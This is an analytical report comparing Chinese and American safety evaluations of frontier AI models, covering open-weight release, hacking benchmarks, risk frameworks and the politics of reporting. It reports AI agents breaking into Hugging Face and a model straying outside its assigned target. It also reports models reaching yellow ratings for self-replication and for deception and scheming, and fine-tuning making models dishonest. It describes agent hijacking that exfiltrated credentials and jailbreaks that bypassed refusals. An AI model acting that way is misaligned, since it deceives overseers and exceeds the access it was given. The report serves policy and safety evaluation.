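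Saxe also argues that no single task limits most cybercrime, so a model that helps a little with many tasks could change it a great deal. With biological weapons, by contrast, one hard stage may stop nearly everyone. If Saxe is right, open-weight models could do serious damage without matching the best American models at exploiting security flaws.

In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned that open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. OpenAI sells competing closed models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. Neither fact refutes his warning, but the break-in was the most damaging incident of the summer and involved models that the public couldn't download.

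One argument for release is that restriction can't work. A columnist for Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", expects that people will eventually run models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on their own computers, and concludes that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. If developers in several countries can build such models, one company's restraint only delays access to them. But defenders can use the delay to prepare, so the argument is stronger against permanent restriction than against temporary restriction.

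UK AISI lists practical benefits of open release, such as privacy and lower costs. Open release also lets researchers study a model and defenders use it without anyone's permission. Some supporters of open release doubted that the danger was real. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited Kimi K3's failure to achieve full code execution on ExploitBench as a sign that the alarm might be exaggerated. Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 the following month greatly weakened that example.

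Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether attackers could get equal help from American models by misleading them or opening new accounts. If they could, public weights would add little. Anthropic's tests suggest that attackers can't easily do this for advanced hacking, because the simple attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed on Claude. For routine intrusions like Vapor Panda's, where familiar methods and stolen keys were enough, a wider range of models would probably be capable enough.

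A developer can postpone publishing weights but can't withdraw them once they are public, which favours caution when the risks are uncertain. Z.ai's two-week delay was a small precaution, but giving most users time to install fixes would take months.

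## What have Chinese researchers and monitoring groups found?

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis found a safety result tied to a named model for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. No major developer had published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control together for a leading text model. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, both in China, have tested Chinese and American models side by side in all three areas.

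### Yellow lines and red lines

In 2025 the two organisations jointly published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. That July, Shanghai AI Laboratory applied it to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

The framework sets two thresholds. A red line is an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning, a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone, and its developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control the release. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both.

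The researchers draw the lines based on the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the abilities the threat requires. For the homework tutor, a red line might be a pupil earning a diploma with essays he never wrote. The yellow line might be a tutor writing essays that teachers can't tell from a pupil's own. Whether a tutor crosses it depends on how well the model writes, whether pupils work at home or in a supervised hall, and how many of them want to cheat. The lines describe events, so somebody still has to judge whether a benchmark result amounts to crossing one.

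| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research (a model that secretly pursues goals of its own during development) | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most possibly yellow |
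| Collusion between agents | No rating |

The biological and chemical result is the least definite. The laboratory tested whether models could find errors in lab procedures, what they knew about hazardous substances, and whether they refused to share that knowledge. It wrote that it could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and that a firmer claim would need a more detailed study of the threats. The tests were too limited to establish whether the models were in that zone.

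Eight of the 18 models were Chinese, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba. The rest came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The laboratory left out its own models and those from Moonshot and Z.ai, and it tested Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of the larger Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its conclusion that no model had crossed a red line therefore doesn't cover the strongest American models of the time.

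The laboratory's conclusion also differs from Fudan University's, mostly because they define "red line" differently. Seven months earlier, Fudan researchers had announced that models including Qwen2.5-72B, which the laboratory also tested, had crossed a red line by copying themselves. Fudan counted a successful copy as the red line, while the laboratory uses the term for an intolerable outcome.

### R1's hacking score, worked through

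The laboratory's main hacking test was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles that CAISI also used in 2025. DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved ten, more than any other model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini each solved nine. A one-puzzle lead is too small to rank the four models, and the laboratory ran Claude 4 Sonnet only with its reasoning mode off.

The researchers then gave each model a capability score and a safety score. For capability, they rescaled every benchmark so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1. On SecEval, a set of questions about computer security, scores ran from 40.5% to 78.5% and R1-0528 got 73.0%, which becomes (73.0 − 40.5) / (78.5 − 40.5) = 0.86. Its rescaled scores average 0.92 over four security tests and 0.89 over eleven general tests of coding, mathematics and other skills. Each group counts for half, so R1-0528's capability score is 0.90.

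The safety score is 1 minus the share of Cybench puzzles solved, so R1-0528 gets 0.75. Meta's smallest Llama model solved none and gets the maximum score of 1.

The laboratory concludes that capability and safety may inherently trade off, since the strongest models had the lowest safety scores. But this definition counts a model as safe if it can't hack, so the result nearly restates the fact that better models solve more puzzles. It doesn't show that a developer couldn't build a strong model that refuses to attack anyone. The capability scores are also relative, so adding one much stronger model would lower all the others' scores.

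Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved two hacking puzzles without its reasoning mode and seven with it. Two other pairs of Alibaba models showed smaller gains with reasoning. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a test run with reasoning switched off can miss much of a model's hacking skill.

Most of the puzzles the models solved were ones that a human team had first solved within 11 minutes. In 83 of the 90 successes, the model's first answer was correct. The laboratory infers that the models can't correct their own mistakes. The test settings may explain some of this, since each model had one run per puzzle and at most 30 messages, which leaves little room for a second approach.

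### The 2026 update

In February 2026 the laboratory published a new version with 13 more recent models. Eight were Chinese, including GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 and MiniMax M2.1, but none was from DeepSeek. The American models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven risk areas but added no biological or chemical results, although that was one of the areas where the 2025 ratings were closest to a warning.

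To test hacking, the team expanded PACEbench, its own set of simulated attacks, to 32 environments. Some of the earlier scenarios already required the model to get past defences, which UK AISI's simulated company network lacks. On Cybench, the models still solved easy and medium-difficulty puzzles but failed those that needed long planning.

When 1% to 5% of the data used for further training was flawed, models became dishonest about unrelated subjects. This result on deception matters more for open-weight models, because anyone who modifies a downloaded model could cause the problem by accident. The team also found that agents that save their own memories and build their own tools could pick up unsafe behaviors while running. Reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection.

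Recent reasoning models were much better than their predecessors at persuading another model to change its opinion. Extra training reduced the size of these opinion shifts by up to 62% without reducing the models' general ability.

### Concordia AI's risk index

According to Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform was the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform tracks hacking, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

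Each model gets a capability score, a safety score and a risk index. The table gives the main benchmarks behind them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Result in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Exploiting software flaws | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | Best score rose from 25 to 40 |
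| BioLP-Bench | Finding errors in biology procedures | Four models beat human experts |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80%; 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry requests | 30% of models refused more than 80%; 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| StrongREJECT | Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
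| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

Concordia's announcement doesn't give the formula for the index, but a made-up one illustrates the effect of combining the two scores. Suppose the index is the capability score multiplied by the fraction by which the safety score falls short of 100. A closed model with 90 for capability and 90 for safety would get 90 × 0.10 = 9. A weaker open-weight model with 70 for capability and 60 for safety would get 70 × 0.40 = 28, about three times as much. If someone then abliterated the weaker model and its safety score fell to 5, its index would rise to 66.5. Unless Concordia's formula allows for such changes, its figures for open-weight models are closer to a minimum.

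Two American model families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, kept a low index in all four areas and were the only ones that consistently scored above 80 against jailbreaks. In hacking, biology and chemistry, the indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell. The index of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. Grok, made by the American company xAI, had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk.

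Concordia also reported that the highest index recorded for any model rose over the year by 31% in hacking, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. These records can only go up, and one badly protected release can raise them even if every other developer improves. The increases are therefore consistent with the falling indices of three Chinese model families.

At the end of May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced first-quarter results under a headline about improving safeguards against misuse and stagnating safety on loss of control. Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Hacking skill did jump in those months, when new releases included GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But the indices rose so much more than the previous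 year's 17% to 50% that changes in the new version may account for some of the increase.

### What the state-linked bodies test

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark for language models since before the private platforms existed. Early rounds included questions on whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine that also handle images against attacks such as prompt injection, according to *Abandoned?* in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI research. Such regular testing was unusual; SuperCLUE-Safety, another Chinese benchmark, had added no new models since January 2024.

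The academy's tests have since moved towards everyday reliability. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* found that the May 2025 update reported only hallucination. All 15 models hallucinated more than 10% of the time. For 2026 the academy invited companies to register their products for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that expects a poor result can choose not to register. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* highlights tests of coding models, smartphones, development platforms and security agents, none of which measures help with weapons.

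The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, debuted alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions that represents China abroad and isn't set up to test models. In July 2026, it organised a workshop on assessing frontier risks at the World AI Conference, with three Tsinghua University institutes among its partners, according to the university's Institute for AI International Governance. The association doesn't appear to have published test results for any model.

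The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance does test for severe risks. Its director, Zeng Yi, wrote the *Study Times* article about a Chernobyl-scale disaster. The institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested more than twenty models on a benchmark that includes catastrophic risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports weaknesses in biology, chemistry, loss of control and self-replication.

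Official documents describe dangerous capabilities that official tests don't yet seem to cover. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of models that deceive evaluators, conceal abilities or acquire system permissions without authorisation, but SemiAnalysis notes that it imposes no duties linked to a model's capability. The draft export ban of October 2026 goes further and, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, would cover AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and replicating itself. Officials would need somebody to measure those success rates to apply the ban. Shanghai AI Laboratory already has tests for hacking and self-replication, but the academy's announced tests don't seem to include either.

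### Money and partners

The laboratory has state money, an advantage private groups lack. Independent AI safety work in China "has basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. China has 539 billionaires, but charities must by law work under the Communist Party's leadership, and Beijing wants them to deliver public services it approves of rather than set their own agenda. This leaves most safety research to the government, universities and firms that sell safety as a service.

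Concordia calls itself an independent social enterprise. It wrote its first framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and in November 2026 it published a second with Z.ai, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Three of the second framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai. Working with a developer gives Concordia influence over how the developer releases models, but also a reason to avoid embarrassing it. In August a Concordia researcher had spoken favourably of Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.3.

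However, Concordia would lose standing with its international colleagues if its ratings seemed to favor Chinese models. Its founder, Brian Tse, sits on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) with two prominent Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, and with Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

### Chinese and foreign results compared

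Chinese and American assessments agree most closely on safeguards. In 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to jailbreak than American ones, and Concordia's first report likewise rated the safeguards of GPT and Claude above those of every other model family. Concordia is a Chinese group and had no patriotic reason to report this, so its result makes CAISI's finding more credible.

Both sides also saw some Chinese models improve. Concordia's indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax were falling by late 2025, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 fairly hard to jailbreak in 2026. But progress was uneven. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven* reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had bypassed DeepSeek's refusals on cyber requests with very little effort.

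The hacking scores look contradictory. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5 scored 74% on Cybench and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40%. Shanghai AI Laboratory had found the best Chinese and American models level at 22.5% to 25%, and the best score in Concordia's report was 40%, although Concordia also tested GPT-5. GPT-5's release date explains part of the difference between CAISI and the laboratory, since the model came out a month after the laboratory finished its tests. The 30-message limit probably explains more, because it holds back models that could have used extra steps. Neither explanation depends on testers favouring their own country's models.

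The laboratory's green rating for hacking was consistent with what METR and Anthropic said about R1 in 2025. GLM-5.3 has since produced working exploits, so the rating is now badly out of date. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot's newest model came within a few points of Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber-related data.

Chinese and foreign testers agree that models beat human experts at some written biology tasks and that most models refuse too few harmful requests. The laboratory was slightly more worried than Anthropic in 2025, since it couldn't rule out a yellow rating for most models. No Chinese group has published a trial with novices in a laboratory, so their ratings, like the foreign ones, lack that evidence.

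Concordia found little variation between models on the chemistry part of WMDP, but scores on the same test in Reflection AI's 2026 evaluation differed by up to 20 points. Reflection tested newer models and didn't let them reason before answering, which may explain the wider spread.

Chinese testers have less access to closed models than CAISI and UK AISI, which can test some of them with the filters off. Shanghai AI Laboratory reached every closed model through its developer's public service, so any refusal counted as a failure and lowered the American scores. The laboratory also tested DeepSeek's models through online services, which CAISI avoids doing. A Chinese group can test GLM-5.3 as thoroughly as CAISI can, but it would need cooperation from OpenAI and Anthropic to measure the full capabilities of their models.

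## How has politics shaped the tests and the way they are reported?

CAISI started publishing evaluations of Chinese models after the White House told it to in July 2025, and its instructions covered much more than dangerous capabilities. Politics has influenced what CAISI tests, but it has had more effect on how officials, members of Congress and think tanks repeat its findings.

### The order to test Chinese models

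The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* told CAISI to study leading Chinese models for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results where appropriate. The instruction appears in a chapter on free speech, beside a plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, linked the instruction to the growing popularity of Chinese models.

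The plan dealt with security under a separate heading. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reports that Trump wanted CAISI and the national security agencies to look for vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy. These included backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody can trigger later. The law firm Steptoe notes that the plan also covers how widely Americans use foreign AI. NIST's list of CAISI's duties includes the state of international AI competition.

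Tests of hacking skill and refusals fit the usual meaning of a dangerous capability assessment, while measures of cost and adoption show how well a rival's product competes. Tests for political narratives are harder to classify, because a chatbot that repeats a government's claims to millions of people may do harm, but not the sudden, severe kind that a cyberattack or a weapon can cause.

CAISI's ties to industry also bear on its independence. NIST describes it as the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing and research, so it works closely with the American companies whose models it compares with Chinese ones.

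### The 2025 announcement and the report beneath it

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set the tone of NIST's announcement on 30 September 2025. He described CAISI's work on DeepSeek as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested only three models from one company, which is too little evidence for a conclusion about foreign AI in general, or even about other Chinese models. NIST also used the word "adversary" twice in its own account of CAISI's duties.

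CAISI's full report was more measured, judging by Cybernews' account. The American models did only slightly better in mathematics and about as well on science questions, and V3.1 was much better than its predecessor at software engineering.

NIST also wrote in its opening line that DeepSeek trailed American models in adoption. In the report, CAISI wrote that Chinese models were by some measures more popular than American open-weight ones. Developers had shared more modified versions of Alibaba's models on Hugging Face than of Google's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's combined. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns only DeepSeek, but someone who read only the opening would underestimate how widely Chinese models had spread.

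One finding was awkward for American companies too. Every developer had claimed a higher score on SWE-bench, the test built from real software bugs, than CAISI measured. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5, and CAISI got 63%. The gaps were larger for gpt-oss and the DeepSeek models. CAISI thought differences in set-up might explain the gaps. NIST left the finding out of the announcement.

The announcement didn't exaggerate the best American model's lead in hacking and software, which it put at "over 20%" more tasks solved. The report's range was 20% to 80%. But the phrase "American AI dominates" didn't reflect CAISI's cautions in the report that its results were preliminary, covered only certain subjects and weren't a definitive verdict on any model.

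NIST treated DeepSeek's low hacking scores as a defect. Two months earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory had used some of the same puzzles but given a model a higher safety score the fewer it solved. Either reading can make sense, depending on whether the question is quality or danger, but switching between them can make any score count against a model. In 2025 American officials presented weak hacking as proof that Chinese AI was inferior, and by late 2026 members of Congress were warning that the risks grew as Chinese models became more capable.

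### Plainer reports in 2026

| CAISI evaluation | Subjects besides ability | A result that favours the developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | Hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives, cost, adoption | Close to American models on science questions |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Political narratives, adoption | Relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Cost | Cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests |
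| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Hijacking, jailbreaks, refusals | No public attack hijacked it |

CAISI published its reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 without a statement from Lutnick and without calling anyone an adversary. It listed V4 Pro's lower cost among its key findings. It called GLM-5.2's results on safeguards and security "mixed", and gave the good results as much prominence as the bad ones.

The scope also narrowed, as CAISI's 2026 assessments left out political narratives even though the administration had specifically asked for them. The CAISI report on GLM-5.2 still reflects some interest in competition, since it includes Z.ai's revenue and stock-market value. Nothing public explains the change in tone. Senior officials may have paid less attention to the later reports, or CAISI's staff may have decided that plain language would make their results more credible abroad.

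### The critics' charges

Hartford, the harshest critic of the 2025 evaluation, calls it a "hit piece" that uses security as a cover for protecting American companies. He discloses that he makes uncensored models, which gives him an interest of his own.

His complaint that CAISI should have compared DeepSeek with open-weight models is right about hijacking but less justified for jailbreaks. NIST's best-known figure, that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions, comes from a comparison with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which are both closed. In the full report, CAISI made a far weaker claim about the American open-weight model gpt-oss, that it was at least as robust to hijacking as every DeepSeek model. In the jailbreak tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models helped with a majority of the malicious requests, while gpt-oss and the closed American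 models did not.

A different objection is that CAISI, as Ticong notes, ran the weights itself, so it tested DeepSeek's models without the filters DeepSeek uses on its own service. The jailbreak results therefore apply to companies or criminals who download the weights, not to people who use DeepSeek's app. NIST's announcement would have been clearer with this distinction.

Hartford makes almost the reverse complaint, that CAISI blurred the risks of using DeepSeek's app with those of running a downloaded copy. He tells readers to run the model at home and watch their network traffic, and predicts they will see no data leave the machine. That is a good answer to the fear that the model itself secretly sends out people's data, and NIST announced no evidence of backdoors. His test doesn't address hijacking, though. An agent needs access to email or the web to be useful, and an attacker who hijacks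 it can make it send out a password from the user's own computer. NIST's description of agents that "exfiltrated user login credentials" refers to simulated attacks of this kind, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for an accusation of spying.

CAISI's claim that American AI was cheaper rests on comparing V3.1 with GPT-5-mini, a much smaller model. Hartford writes that CAISI gave no methodology and that the claim was about the price per token. But CAISI measured the cost of whole tasks, which can be high even when tokens are cheap if a model uses many of them. It found GPT-5-mini significantly cheaper on 11 of 13 benchmarks, and said it chose that model because the two performed similarly. That is a fair basis for comparison, since customers pay for results rather than model size. A similar comparison in 2026 favoured V4 Pro, which is the best evidence that CAISI didn't rig the method.

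Hartford also asks why CAISI tested only for Chinese bias, probably because its mandate mentions only Chinese models in connection with talking points. CAISI's score can't measure an American model's loyalty to its own government, because the list contains only the Chinese party's claims. A tester could measure that by compiling a similar list of the White House's disputed claims and asking both countries' models about them.

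He is less convincing when he describes the evaluation as an attack on open models in general. The Action Plan encourages open-weight models and says America needs leading ones "founded on American values". The administration objects to Chinese leadership in open models.

### How "12 times" travelled

Each time somebody repeated the hijacking figure, it lost some of its limits.

| Source | Whose agents | Compared with |
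|---|---|---|
| NIST, September 2025 | R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, on average | The US frontier models that CAISI evaluated |
| Axios, October 2025 | DeepSeek's most secure model, on average | US frontier models |
| Remler, June 2026 | "DeepSeek-based agents" | "their U.S. counterparts" |

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) kept most of the wording but quoted people who went further. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for his effort to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said it confirmed that "PRC models are easier to subvert". He was extending a result about one company to a whole country, which CAISI's later work on GLM-5.2 shows was premature.

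Remler (2026) presented the figure as a current fact about DeepSeek in the summary of *Red Lines*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. By then DeepSeek had released V4 Pro, which CAISI hadn't tested for hijacking. Remler also left out that the attacks were simulated. His claim may still be roughly right, because V4 Pro did badly against prompt injection in Ubicloud's later test, but CAISI's figure for an older model doesn't establish it.

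Remler's use of the figure contradicts his main argument. He wants policymakers to measure what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms, without ranking them against American ones, but he cites a ratio to American models as evidence. An absolute figure would be the percentage of attacks that succeeded. When CAISI later summarised the result, it left out the ratio and said only that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than the leading American ones.

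At least one distortion made DeepSeek look better. NIST said the American model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less, but MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more. If a job costs $65 with GPT-5-mini and $100 with DeepSeek, DeepSeek is 54% more expensive.

### Think tanks and Congress

Remler draws other conclusions that also go too far, though his evidence is good. He writes that Chinese models grow more ideological with each generation, citing the rise in DeepSeek's Chinese-language score from 9.3% for R1 to 25.7% for R1-0528. But the later V3.1 scored only 12%. He also concludes that Chinese developers have "done nothing" about biological risks, even though he reports that Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking refuse most harmful biology questions. His evidence supports the narrower criticism that safeguards in several Chinese model families collapsed from one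 release to the next.

His main proposal is that the Commerce Department should publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. He reasonably complains that its first three assessments came out weeks or months late. But CAISI took 22 days from the release of GLM-5.2 to finish its assessment, and another nine to publish it. UK AISI and CAISI needed a week to run only some of their tests on Kimi K3. A three-day assessment would have to rely on standard public attacks, none of which hijacked GLM-5.2. It would probably have missed the weaknesses that CAISI's automated search found, and so made the model look safer than it was.

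Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for Remler's paper. CNAS says that it keeps editorial control and doesn't lobby.

In April 2025, five months before CAISI's evaluation, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers and copying American models. Axios describes the evaluation as the first comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek by a government agency. CAISI's tests are relevant to the censorship charge, but they can't settle whether DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, because CAISI never used DeepSeek's service.

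The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models on 20 November, in which the chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Kaushik had made the same comparison a year earlier, saying the spread of Chinese models was "like Huawei on steroids". Small American telephone companies kept buying the equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

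The comparison is a useful warning about price but a poor guide to how hard it is to switch. A company that runs an open-weight model can often replace it by changing software, with no equipment to swap on radio masts. Remler makes the strongest counterargument, that code written with a Chinese model can end up in a defence contractor's systems, where nobody will know to look for it.

The committee found that cost helps drive adoption and that the United States has no open-weight model to match the Chinese ones on price and performance. This is hard to reconcile with CAISI's message in September 2025 that DeepSeek trailed on cost. The committee also warned that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. A benchmark wouldn't reveal a well-hidden backdoor, but that is true of any model, including American ones, and by this reasoning no test could clear a Chinese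 model. The committee put some of its evidence in a classified annex, so the public can't judge it.

Even a count that looks neutral can be slanted. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of Chinese releases but, as The Indian Express notes, gave no comparable figure for American companies.

### One lag, several lessons

Lutnick took DeepSeek's lag as proof of American dominance. Mahmood, testifying to the House Select Committee, used an estimate that China was about seven months behind to call for new government offices to counter Chinese theft of American AI. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese developers avoided "falling irrecoverably behind" only through a campaign that the Communist Party's security apparatus supported.

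Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that democracies could slow AI development only by as much as they led China. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of China drives the debate more than the measured gap does. People have drawn different conclusions from the same gap of six to eight months, which supports this view. If no lead would be considered large enough, better measurements of the gap won't settle the debate.

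### Anthropic and the advisory on distillation

The charge of theft rests mainly on distillation. In September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about it, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said the companies did this through millions of requests, often using intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. By mid-2026, Z.ai had allegedly used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

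The agencies judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaign. The America First Policy Institute made the stronger claim that the government supported it. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training a model, because it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

The token counts measure how much text the companies collected, not how much of their models' ability came from it. A few billion tokens is tiny beside the trillions used in a large model's initial training, but it could still matter a good deal in the later stages, where a developer trains the model to reason through problems or operate tools. The agencies say Moonshot used distilled data in those stages. The House committee's finding that "much" of China's apparent progress depends on American models is therefore plausible but unproven.

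Distillation also has little bearing on how dangerous a model is. If GLM-5.3 can build a working exploit, the exploit is just as harmful whether the model learned the skill through Z.ai's own research or from the outputs of Anthropic's model. Distillation matters more for forecasts, because a Chinese developer that depends on American models would fall behind if it lost access to them. Ahmed reports signs that this was happening to DeepSeek in November, but the United States was tightening access to chips at the same time, so the effects are hard to separate.

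The recommended defences could interfere with independent testing. The agencies advise American companies to watch for accounts that run around the clock, and to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. A benchmark run can look similar, because a program may send thousands of requests day and night. The agencies want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. But companies may not tell Chinese testers such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, which reach American models through public services. In that case, future Chinese comparisons could understate American models' capabilities without anyone noticing.

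Anthropic gains from the advisory because Claude is one of the copied models. Kumari reports that after testing GLM-5.3, Anthropic also asked governments to run independent safety tests on sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors. Anthropic's own models would presumably face the same tests, so the request isn't simply an attempt to handicap a rival. But Anthropic also wants developers to put safeguards around models with advanced hacking skills, which would be much harder for a company that publishes its weights.

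### Reactions in China

When several governments barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, China's foreign ministry accused them of politicising trade and technology. No Chinese official or developer appears to have published a technical rebuttal of CAISI's results.

*美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), published on the business site 虎嗅网, contains a Chinese translation of Remler's paper and a preface by 文化纵横, the magazine that translated it. The preface calls the paper a product of confrontational thinking and asks readers to approach it critically. It argues that the United States has long used its control of software, finance and satellites as a weapon, for instance against Russia, and that American hawks fear Chinese AI because it weakens that control. It describes the various "security threats" as ways of lobbying the American state to hold China back.

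The site's headline and summary changed the paper in a different direction, presenting Remler's warning to Chinese readers partly as a compliment. According to the headline, American hawks have made a rare admission of defeat on two fronts. The summary leads with how close Chinese models have come on coding tests, but Remler used those scores to argue that the models were already useful to the Chinese military. The headline also describes his 72-hour proposal as a time limit for vetting Chinese models, although he asked only for published assessments.

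Some people in the Chinese industry say it is behind. Remler quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who said in early 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". Chinese companies that want more chips or state support have a reason to stress their difficulties, just as American companies have a reason to stress Chinese progress. Still, Tang's statement makes it harder to dismiss the measured lag as American propaganda. Ahmed reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their advances depend on distillation.

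### Testers without a political sponsor

Testers outside the US government, including some in China, broadly agree with CAISI that DeepSeek's refusals were weak in 2025 and that Chinese models lag in hacking. DeepSeek's models also did worse in these testers' hijacking tests, but the results give less support to the size of the gap CAISI reported, which its choice of comparison made look larger.

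The 2025 announcement's claims about cost have held up worst. In November 2026, the Israeli company A Security tested its own hacking system with seven different models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 to find with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and between $9.54 and $31.85 with the closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49 per flaw, which is within the closed models' range. The figures cover only part of the system, so a full scan would cost more.

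The same test also challenges the view that Chinese models always trail in security work. A Security planted 14 flaws in each of its purpose-built websites, which no model could have seen in training. DeepSeek found 93% of them, or 13 out of 14, in every run, and GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The comparison left out Anthropic's models and OpenAI's strongest, GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show that China has caught up. A Security sells security testing, so it benefits when cheap models work well with its software. But it also reported that the winner, DeepSeek, strayed outside its assigned target about twice as often as the other models. That would hardly matter to an attacker, but it might matter to a company testing its own network.
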